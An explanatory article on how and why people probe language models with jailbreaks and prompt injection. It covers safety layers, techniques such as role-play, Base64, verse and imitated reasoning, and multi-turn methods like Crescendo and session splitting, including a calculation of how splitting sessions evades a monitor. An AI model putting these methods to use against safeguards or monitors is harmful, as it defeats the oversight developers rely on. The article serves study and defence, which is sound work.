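# How and why people probe AI models with adversarial prompts

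## What is adversarial probing of an AI model?

Adversarial probing means giving an AI model inputs meant to make it behave in ways its developer did not intend. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the inputs are mostly ordinary sentences. A prober needs no access to the developer's computers and often no programming skill. The practice took its present form in the autumn of 2022, when people outside the AI companies began to share examples in public.

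### The layers of a deployed model

The product a customer knows as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is a stack of several systems, and a prober who gets past one system may still run into the next.

The underlying language model is a program that its developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. If the developer stops there, the model continues whatever text it receives, and it contains no list of forbidden subjects.

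The next stage, refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests. In *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) name the two usual methods as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a curated set of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. Either method leaves gaps in the model's tendency to refuse. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives reasons why its models still depart from its published rules. No training process covers every situation that arises in real use, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes.

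The third layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every user's message. The developer who writes it often works for another company that has built a product on the model. A bank's system prompt, for example, might tell the model to discuss only banking. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with its own rules first, the developer's second and the user's third. But the system prompt reaches the model as text in the same stream as the user's messages, and the model follows the ranking only because it was trained to, since no separate mechanism enforces it. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, describes 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models identify a passage's source more by its style than by the labels that mark it.

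A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude adapted to the job, and that it can run several at once, each looking for one kind of harm. When a classifier detects a problem, the system may quietly add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, or it may stop the reply. With Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, the system may also pass the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

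Setting a classifier's threshold involves a tradeoff between missing dangerous requests and blocking legitimate ones (false positives). Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that it blocks to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. A wider margin produces more false positives, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Monitoring is the last layer, and much of it happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then examines the summaries for each account, which can expose misuse that looks harmless message by message, such as an automated propaganda campaign. It may then warn the user or ban the account, so a prober who gets a forbidden answer may still lose the account later. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between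 July and December 2025. That number covers breaches of any of its terms, including the rules on which countries it serves, so it is a poor measure of how many people attempted bypasses.

The companies acknowledge that no single layer is enough. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, states that the models' behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk.

### What a prober can see and change

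In a chat app, a prober controls the wording, number and order of messages, any attached files, and when to abandon a conversation and start a new one. Someone who pays for programming access (the API) can also write the system prompt, and some APIs accept kinds of input that the chat app does not. Probers can also plant text in places a model may later read, such as a web page. They have no access to the model's internal parameters, its training or the classifiers. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download one and run it without a company's classifiers or monitoring.

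A prober sees only the reply and has to guess which layer of the system produced it. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic tells the user that a weaker model has answered. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points to another category of safeguard, which appeared in the model's system card, the technical document published with it, but not in the launch announcement. These measures limited the model's help with building frontier AI systems, and Willison (2026) complained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users could not see them at work. A weak answer might therefore mean that the model lacked the skill or that a safeguard had limited its answer. Probers who report that a technique "worked" or "failed" are often guessing which part of the system they tested.

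### Four terms and one translation app

Prompt engineering means wording an input so that a model gives the output the user wants. Everyone who uses these systems does some of it, and adversarial probing is largely the same skill used against the developer's wishes.

People use three other terms loosely. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow someone else's instructions. It is direct when the user enters the text, and indirect when the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Red teaming is testing a system by acting as its adversary, with the aim of improving it.

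An app that translates English into French can illustrate the difference between prompt engineering and prompt injection. The developer writes one instruction, which the software joins to whatever the user types. Refining that instruction until the French reads well is prompt engineering. If a user types a sentence telling the model to write a Spanish poem about a pirate instead of translating, and the app produces the poem, that is direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison has used this example for years (*Prompt injection*, 2025). The user has overridden the developer's instruction but hasn't bypassed a safety rule, since pirate poems are allowed. If the same sentence is hidden in a web page that an unsuspecting user asks the app to translate, the injection is indirect and the user is the victim.

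Now suppose the developer has trained the model never to swear. A user who finds a prompt that makes it swear has jailbroken it, whether or not the model is part of a translation app. If the developer hired that user to look for such prompts and fix the weaknesses they expose, the work is red teaming, even if the prompts are identical.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap when the safeguard is written in the system prompt. If the ban on swearing is only a line in the app's instructions, text that displaces those instructions also removes the ban, so one message is both an injection and a jailbreak. Willison notes that many chat products keep some of their safety rules there. The overlap has caused disagreement over definitions. NIST, the US standards agency, treated jailbreaking as a part of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks. Willison called this a misclassification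 in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*.

A company that ignores the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection can buy the wrong protection. A filter trained on known jailbreaks flags requests that seem harmful. An email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures seems harmless, and the filter cannot tell from the wording that a stranger wrote it. Injection can also happen without an attacker. In June 2024 a developer built a chatbot that answered questions from the manual for one of Willison's programs. When the developer asked it the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the manual's release notes contained a sample prompt asking a model to play one.

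### Unintended by whom?

What counts as adversarial probing depends on what the developer intended, so the same output can be a breach in one product and an ordinary answer in another. In 2022, system prompts looked like trade secrets, and getting a product to print one counted as an attack. Peng and colleagues still list such leaks as a security risk. Anthropic, however, publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps and says it does not try to stop the model from revealing them.

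The point holds even within a single company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a task that requires a bypass on Fable can be permitted on Mythos. What counts as a bypass also changes over time. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in the company's tests. A student who was rewording a homework question in July to get around the block may no longer have needed to by mid-August.

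OpenAI's rules are relative in the same way. Some are hard limits that nobody outside the company can lift, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, while others are defaults. By default the model should not insult people, but a user who asks for a comic roast should get one, and that request doesn't bypass any rule. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". This helps only to a degree, because the company writes the rules slightly ahead of what its models can do. A model may therefore depart from a rule because its training has not caught up, even if nobody has used a clever prompt.

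### From a Twitter joke to agents

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which a line of text made OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon a translation task. Within a day or so, Willison (2022) named the trick in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, an old weakness in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the input contains a command of its own. (Jon Cefalu, who runs the security start-up Preamble, says he had found the problem first.) Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped language models would get the same fix, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the way these models work.

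The first public case came within days. A recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to post cheerful replies to any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to post nonsense, its own instructions and threats against the president.

ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022 with much stronger refusals, and people almost immediately began getting round them for fun. In *A new AI game*, written in ChatGPT's first week, Willison (2022) treats this as a party game and mentions that people were already calling it "jailbreaking". The press joined in, and a typical headline was Vice's *OpenAI’s New Chatbot Will Tell You How to Shoplift And Make Explosives*. Willison later described the usual damage at the time as the "screenshot attack", in which someone gets a chatbot to say something embarrassing and posts a screenshot. This was bad publicity for the company, but the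 harm to everyone else was mostly slight, since the information was seldom hard to find elsewhere.

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, opened a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on which ones worked. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) found anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors among the participants, and traced the word "jailbreak" to the practice of unlocking iPhones to install unapproved apps. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company encouraged people to push its models' limits, but would warn, suspend or even ban those who kept asking for prohibited content. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the activity "democratized red teaming" and raised the possibility of paying for results.

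By then the systems were starting to do more than generate text. Willison's *205 posts tagged “chatgpt”* records that on 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look up restaurants and fetch data from other services. Around the same time Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, added a line to his own web page, in white text on a white background, that named a fictional evil AI as one of his friends. A day or two later Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it as fact. Indirect injection reaches a model by the same route, but the planted text is an instruction rather than a false statement.

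That route matters far more once the model is an agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a core language model, a planning component, a memory, and tools such as web search or control of other software. In its example, a user asks for 20 apples in a shopping cart, and an attacker's interference makes the agent add 10 bananas. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could steer an early Claude agent that operated a desktop computer, as Willison reported in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*.

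The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can do, so some of the more convincing advice is to limit the agent's powers rather than rely on its judgement. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief described prompt injection as unsolved. The same month, Meta proposed a "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted material, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with only the first and third properties can still do harm, and Meta changed the label on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

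Three groups of people do most of the probing. Hobbyists and ordinary users do it out of curiosity, for fun, or to get past a refusal they think is silly. Researchers and professional testers look for weaknesses so that someone can measure or fix them. Attackers want what the safeguard withholds, or want to turn another person's agent against its owner. The prompts are harder to divide among these groups, and a site like Albert's was open to all three.

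## How do people get past a model's refusals in a single message, and why does it work?

Safety-trained models refuse most plainly stated harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested 32 such requests, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models at the time. GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. The researchers then tried 28 ways of rewording each request, and each model answered at least one version of every request.

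In most such rewordings, the prober sets up a role or story, claims authority or a good purpose, tries to persuade the model, disguises the request in another language or form, or adds instructions that conflict with refusing. A program can also search for wording that works. These categories describe what the prober does, but they don't explain why the refusal fails.

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2026) added a third, lack of robustness, and sorted the published techniques under the three causes. Some of this is educated guesswork, because the companies keep the details of their safety training private and Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their ideas only indirectly.

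### Competing objectives

A chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a message can make them conflict, so that refusing would go against what the model learned about predicting text or following instructions. This conflict is called "competing objectives."

Wei and colleagues tested a technique in which the message asks the model to begin its reply with a set phrase. The phrase is harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model uses it. If the phrase sounds like the start of a willing answer, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because one seldom does in the text the model learned from. On GPT-4 this worked for seven of 32 requests, compared with two when the researchers replaced the phrase with a simple greeting. Messages that ruled out the usual language of refusal got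 answers to eight of the 32 requests, and to none when the researchers reversed the rules. The numbers are small, but the two messages in each pair look much alike, so length or oddity alone can't explain the difference.

Peláez-González and colleagues cite a related hypothesis, that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. If so, a model with safety training and one without it would complete a half-written answer in much the same way. Chat apps do not let users write the start of the model's answer, but some APIs have. In 2025, Willison highlighted a passage in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 that described such attempts through the API as sometimes effective.

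Role-play and fiction prompts exploit the same conflict. The message asks the model to play a character and stay in the role, and refusing would mean breaking character. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions. Developers can't train models to refuse all such requests without also turning away novelists who want help writing villains.

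Other messages claim authority or a good purpose. The user says that they work for the developer, that the model is running in a special mode without limits, or that the question is for a class. The model can't check these claims, but it can't ignore them altogether, because honest users also make them and a stated purpose often changes what a good answer looks like.

Persuasion is a more surprising method in this group, since a program has no feelings to appeal to. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) traces its effectiveness to the training text. Models learn from enormous amounts of human dialogue in which people argue, flatter, plead, cite experts and claim to be in a hurry, and the other person often gives in, so models learn that pattern. Peláez-González and colleagues class persuasion under competing objectives because it gives the model a second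 aim, such as being considerate or deferring to an expert, that conflicts with refusing.

They also picture the conflict by imagining that every possible answer gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. A clear, accurate answer to a dangerous question scores high on both. Training has to set how much helpfulness is enough to outweigh a given amount of harm, so a message that makes answering look more helpful, for example by presenting the request as educational, can get the model to answer.

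Wei and colleagues doubt that bigger models or more data will remove the problem, because the conflict is in the training formula. Their example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on. Its training rewards the model for answers that people prefer, penalizes it for drifting from its earlier version, and rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Even the stage that teaches safety therefore gives up some safety to preserve prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full fix may require developers to build in human values from the start of training.

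### Mismatched generalization

A model's safety training covers a far smaller collection of examples than its general training, which covers a large part of the internet. As a result, the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusals don't cover, a gap called mismatched generalization. If a request arrives in a form the model can process but its safety training never included, the model may answer it.

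Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 from its general training. In the most effective version of the attack, it answered 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was less vulnerable because it mostly couldn't read the encoded requests. It answered only 3% of them, and 91% of its replies were too muddled to count as either an answer or a refusal.

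The same reasoning applies to languages that are rare in the training data, simple ciphers, and words drawn with keyboard characters. It also applies to new kinds of input, such as images. Developers can collect millions of pictures from the web to teach a model to read images, but people have to make most of the safety examples. Peláez-González and colleagues therefore expect each new kind of input to widen the gap, and they cite attacks that put a harmful request in an image as text.

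Rewriting a harmful request as a poem can get past a model's refusals. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, in English and Italian. They sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, 62% of the poems got an unsafe answer. The team also had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, and about 43% of those got an unsafe answer.

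The requests converted into verse are the better evidence, because each one also exists in prose and nobody hand-picked the poems. Verse clearly succeeded more often than prose, but the paper is inconsistent about the difference, giving success rates up to 18 times higher in its abstract and up to three times higher in its introduction. It also defined "unsafe" broadly, so a reply could count as unsafe merely for engaging willingly with the request.

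Nobody has fully explained the result. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that metaphor and rhythm disrupt the pattern-matching that refusals depend on, but they leave testing this to later work. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) also reported that the reason was not entirely clear. A shortage of poems in the safety training would be consistent with the result, but an unusual form is not enough by itself. When Wei and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking digits, GPT-4 answered only 9% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none, although both models could probably read the altered text.

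### Lack of robustness

The last cause is an old problem in machine learning, which is that some of the rules a model learns fit accidents in its training examples. A small change that wouldn't matter to a person can then completely change the output. Researchers first studied this in image recognition, where a program can make a system misread a picture by slightly altering its pixels. Peláez-González and colleagues apply the idea to refusals. Safety training may include too few examples of a harmful subject, so the model refuses the requests it was trained on but answers a similar one.

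An automated search repeatedly changes the wording of a request and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to answering. Someone with a copy of the model's parameters can calculate which changes will help. Someone without a copy can run the search on an open-weight model, and the result sometimes works on the target model too. A second language model can also propose and refine the rewordings. Searching over text is harder than searching over images because a program has to swap whole words or pieces of words, whereas it can adjust pixels by tiny amounts. A filter that measures how improbable the text is can catch the gibberish that some searches produce, but not the readable sentences that others produce.

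*Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, reports success rates of 90–99% for advanced automated attacks on open-weight models and 80–94% for attacks on proprietary models, whose internals the attacker can't see. These figures depend on how success is judged, and the survey found that agreement among automated judges ranged from 70% to 93%.

Lack of robustness and mismatched generalization are hard to tell apart in practice. Both result from too few safety examples for some kinds of input, and they differ in how far those inputs are from the examples the model did see. For example, Peláez-González and colleagues classify paraphrase under robustness, while Giarrusso and colleagues group it with encodings and rare languages, in a family they link to mismatched generalization.

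Many successful messages also exploit more than one cause. In Wei and colleagues' test, the best combination of techniques got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, far more than any of those techniques did alone. Peláez-González and colleagues classify such combinations separately and consider them the most persistent threat, because a defence against one cause does not address the others.

### An experiment with 48 students

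Most of these numbers come from researchers who ran prepared prompts through a model, but Giarrusso and colleagues watched people improvise. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome a two-hour session each with Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Of the nine tasks, three concerned data (drawing out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information), three the model's answers (physical harm, other harm and false statements), and three the system prompt (breaking an arbitrary rule in it, revealing a secret word and revealing the prompt itself).

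The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of them (about 14%) succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation by hand with the techniques it contained. Many contained several, so one conversation can count in more than one row below.

| Family | Principle | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story, game or research project | 696 | 15.1% |
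| Goal conflict | Attaches instructions that clash with refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion, expert authority, urgency or insistence | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Introduces false premises, bad examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the language, spelling or form | 139 | 9.4% |
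| Privilege escalation | Claims special rights or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| Automatic triggers | Reuses text that an earlier automated search had found | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here means filling the conversation with misleading material, often over several messages, rather than the usual tampering with a model's training data. The conversations averaged about three messages each, so the test was not limited to single messages.

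The table is a good guide to what people try. Half of the conversations used a role or a story. The most common technique students tried by itself was presenting the request as part of something respectable, such as academic research. Thirty-six of the 48 students tried this, and it was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks.

The table is much weaker as a ranking of what works, because the students chose techniques to suit their tasks, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, which raises the success rates of the techniques used there. The highest success rate in the table is based on 12 successes in 51 conversations. The safest comparison is between plain requests, which worked 6% of the time, and requests that used any technique, which worked about 14% of the time.

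Two results do fit the theory. Dictating the opening of the reply, which Wei and colleagues had used to demonstrate competing objectives, succeeded in 31% of the conversations where students tried it, well above the average for its family. Encodings succeeded least often of the seven families, likely because Minerva-7B is too small to decode many of them, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with Base64.

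Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether a much stronger model, GPT-5, could recognize the students' jailbreak attempts from the user's side of 91 successful conversations. They left out the system-prompt tasks because the user's intent there was too debatable. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of the conversations as jailbreak attempts. When the researchers gave it their list of techniques, it recognized 78.0%, including 13 conversations it had missed before, but it now missed two it had recognized. It missed 18 both with and without the list.

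GPT-5 was far worse at naming the techniques than at detecting an attack. It identified 22% of the families present without the list and 26% with it. The detection test contained no innocent conversations, so a system that labelled every user an attacker would have scored 100%. The gain from the list is encouraging, but without a count of false positives, we can't tell how well GPT-5 would work as a filter.

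### What happens inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether those numbers could be used to predict if a jailbreak will succeed before the model starts its reply. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods, ran them on five small open-weight models, and trained simple classifiers to tell successes from failures using only the numbers at the end of the prompt. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

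The researchers then retrained the classifiers, leaving out one method at a time, and tested them on the missing method. Accuracy averaged below 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with no special safety training. Kirch and colleagues found no internal feature shared by all jailbreaks. Several earlier researchers had suggested there might be one, which would have made a single general defence possible. Instead, different methods seem to produce the same result through different internal mechanisms.

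A classifier might detect something that merely accompanies a successful jailbreak, so the team also altered the models' internal numbers in the direction that the best classifier associated with success. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests in plain words. The models complied with about 41% of them on average, compared with 21% without the change. Altering the numbers in the opposite direction cut compliance to about 5%. This is good evidence that these internal features help cause the failure to refuse. But all five models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, and Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a shared feature their classifiers were too simple to find.

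Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, traced one group of techniques to models' tendency to judge where a text comes from by its style more than by its label. Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has its own label, and the model learns to act on its conclusions. The label is meant to prevent the model from giving the same trust to text written by anyone else.

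To see whether it does, Ye and colleagues measured which source a model internally assigns to a passage. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each source's label in turn and trained a classifier to recover the label from the model's internal numbers. Because the words were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect. They then tried it on a conversation about gardening, where changing or removing the labels made almost no difference. Passages from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% under a label that marked them as the user's.

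This suggested a new kind of jailbreak, in which the user's message includes text that imitates the model's private reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time on these models. The imitation succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of them and between 17% and 52% of the time on the three versions of GPT-5. (The figures for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's own reports, so the comparison is not exact.)

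In follow-up tests, the researchers first filled the imitation reasoning with absurd justifications. It worked about as well as with plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models were evidently not weighing the argument. The researchers then reworded the argument so that it no longer resembled the model's way of reasoning but still meant the same thing to a human reader. Success fell from 61% to 10%.

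The internal measure followed the same pattern. On average, the imitations scored 79% as reasoning, the models' genuine reasoning scored 68%, and the reworded versions scored 29%. When Ye and colleagues ranked all 626 attempts by this score, attempts in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and those in the highest group 90%.

The same measure also predicted when indirect prompt injection would succeed. In 1,000 trials, the researchers hid a command in a web page and told an agent to summarize the page. They varied the text around the command to make the command seem more or less like something the user had said. The lowest-scoring group of attempts succeeded 2% of the time, and the highest-scoring group 70%. The classifier results may also explain why long system prompts become less effective, a puzzle other researchers had reported. The later a passage comes in the conversation, the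 less the model treats it as the developer's, even when it has the developer's label.

### Do these explanations predict anything?

A taxonomy can classify every known jailbreak without helping to predict the next one. Of the three causes, lack of robustness is the least useful for prediction. It implies that a long enough search will probably find a jailbreak, but not where to look.

Mismatched generalization has a better record. In 2023 Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably read a certain simple cipher, and warned that each new ability of this kind might open another way around safety training. The success of prompts written in verse two years later fits that warning, but the theory did not predict verse specifically, and it does not explain why one unusual form works and another fails. Testers can use it to focus on areas where a model's abilities have recently grown,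 though this guidance is not very precise.

The theory of competing objectives makes sharper predictions, at least about pairs of messages. If the theory is right, changing only the pressure in a message should change the result, and it did in both of Wei and colleagues' comparisons. Predicting whether a new message will work is harder, because nobody outside the AI companies can measure how strongly each objective influences the model.

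Role confusion comes closest to a predictive theory. It led Ye and colleagues to a new jailbreak, correctly predicted that rewording would stop the jailbreak from working, and can be measured for each attempt before the model replies. But it is narrower than other explanations. It covers text that poses as coming from a more trusted source, and does little to explain why a sad story or a sonnet works. Ye and colleagues measured the internals of four mid-sized models, and they leave open whether other model families work the same way.

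Ye and colleagues' result is compatible with the failure of Kirch and colleagues' classifiers on new methods because the two teams measured different things. Kirch and colleagues trained on successful jailbreaks, so their classifiers could learn features specific to particular methods. Ye and colleagues trained their classifier on harmless web text, without any attacks. Their approach seems more promising for anticipating new jailbreaks, though it depends on having guessed the right thing to measure.

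Stronger models block many individual prompts that once worked, but there is no good evidence that they block a whole family of them. Role-play came closest to being fully blocked. One of the most popular role-play prompts on the Jailbreak Chat website got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 97% of Wei and colleagues' requests and GPT-4 to answer 75%, but Claude v1.3 answered none and refused every role-play they tried. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play, so it had apparently learned to reject the format as well as harmful requests. Other techniques still got past it on all 32 requests. Encodings, by contrast, became more of a problem as models improved.

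Ye and colleagues believe that recent models resist standard jailbreaks largely because they have memorized them. They therefore call defence "a perpetual whack-a-mole game", in a phrase Willison quotes. Their own figures allow a more hopeful reading, because the GPT-5 models resisted the imitation of reasoning much better than OpenAI's earlier models did, even though the method was new. The experiment does not show whether something in GPT-5's training carried over to an unfamiliar attack or its style of reasoning was harder to copy.

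Memorizing attacks also has a drawback. A model that learns to treat anything resembling its private reasoning as untrustworthy will treat its real reasoning the same way, since it cannot reliably tell real reasoning from an imitation. Likewise, an agent that treats every instruction to upload a file as suspicious will hesitate when its own user asks it to upload one.

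## What changes when probing is spread over many messages?

Multi-turn probing spreads an attempt over several messages or several separate conversations. A refusal ends a single-message test, but in a chat the user can reply to it.

With each new message, a chatbot's software gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the model predicts what comes next. If the model has already discussed a subject helpfully for several messages, it is more likely to keep helping. In 2024 Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft described a method that relies on this, called Crescendo. It begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject, building on the model's answers. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, credit the Microsoft team with showing that a harmless opening makes harmful text more probable later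 in the conversation.

The prober also learns from each reply. A refusal gives a clue to what caused it, and a partial answer shows what the model will discuss. Researchers often automate this loop with two more language models. One, the judge, scores how close a reply comes to the goal, and the other uses the score to revise the next message.

When probing is spread over many messages, each message can pass for an ordinary question without revealing the aim, while the answers add up to something the model would have refused to provide all at once.

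### Four ways to organize an attempt

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 45 published multi-turn methods into four patterns, based on how the prober organizes the harmful aim over the conversation.

In dialogue escalation, the early messages change how the model interprets the later ones. The user may move from mild to sensitive topics, set up a context that makes the final request seem natural, or collect an answer in parts.

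In strategy refinement, the prober keeps the same goal but plans or changes the approach. The simplest version follows a plan written in advance. Other versions adjust the plan according to a score, or use a language model to analyze each refusal and suggest what to try next.

Trajectory branching means running several versions of a conversation side by side. The prober abandons the unpromising ones and uses what they revealed to guide the rest.

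Session splitting is task decomposition across separate conversations. The prober asks for one harmless-looking part of the task in each conversation and combines the answers elsewhere, so no conversation contains the full request.

Many methods use more than one pattern. Two reviewers classified the 45 methods and agreed on 40 before discussing the rest, so the categories are reasonably clear but not sharply separated.

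### What a monitor has to see

For defenders, the main result is that the way a prober organizes an attempt determines how much a monitor must check to detect it. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that check one message and its reply, a whole session, or several linked sessions. Escalation usually becomes visible only over a whole session. Strategy refinement varies by method, and Li and colleagues list some methods as detectable from a single message. Recognizing branching requires comparing related conversations, and recognizing session splitting requires linking sessions that may have nothing obvious in common.

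Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks whenever it puts the chance of harm above 50%. Suppose too that every message in one conversation is three times as likely to come from a harmful conversation as from an innocent one. A filter that reads one message at a time starts from odds of 1 to 999, multiplies them by three, and gets a 0.3% chance of harm. It gets the same result for every message, so it never blocks.

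With each message, a monitor that reads the whole session triples its odds that the user is probing. Its estimate reaches 42% after six messages and 69% after seven, so it blocks at the seventh. If the prober splits those messages into a session of four and a session of three, the estimates reach only 7.5% and 2.6%. The monitor would have to link the two sessions to reach 69%.

The calculation treats each message as independent evidence, but real messages aren't. A toxicology student may ask seven related questions in a row, and a monitor that counted each one as a separate sign of harm would block the student too.

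### Is it the length or the order?

A long conversation might weaken a model's refusals because of its length alone, or because of which messages the prober sends and in what order. Most published methods change both at once, so Li and colleagues ran experiments to separate their effects.

The first study used a method named after the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The researchers compared asking outright, repeating the request with slight rewording after each refusal, and working up to the request from safe, related topics. The last two approaches produced conversations of similar length.

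| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask outright | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeat the request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Work up to it | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six percentage points, so persistence explains very little. But each repeat of a harmful request also restates the aim, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the messages' order from the effect of their content.

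In the second experiment, the researchers asked each of seven open-weight models a fixed number of preliminary questions before making the final request. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in a jumbled order. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was 89% when the questions became more harmful, 77% when they stayed mild and 60% when the order was jumbled.

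The effect of question order varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On two versions of Vicuna, an early open-weight chatbot, mild questions worked exactly as well as the rising order. On Llama-3, the rising order succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for the jumbled order. Mild questions alone therefore seem to account for part of the success. Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that the way the context is organized contributes something beyond its amount.

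One comparison tested three versions of strategy refinement on the same attack system, with the same limits on messages and retries. Against GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, a plan that adjusted to feedback 64%, and a team of planning agents 82%. The versions ranked in the same order on the other three models. Each version had more planning resources than the one before, so the gain doesn't come from adaptation alone.

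### How far to trust the percentages

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give good reason to be careful with all such figures. They ran five published multi-turn methods on the same 159 harmful requests, and controlled how much searching the attacker may do and who decides whether an attack has worked, both of which researchers usually choose for themselves.

Cutting the attacker's budget from 50 exchanges to 10 and banning restarts lowered the success rates of three of the five methods by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target model. The success rates of the other two, Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door method, fell by no more than eight points.

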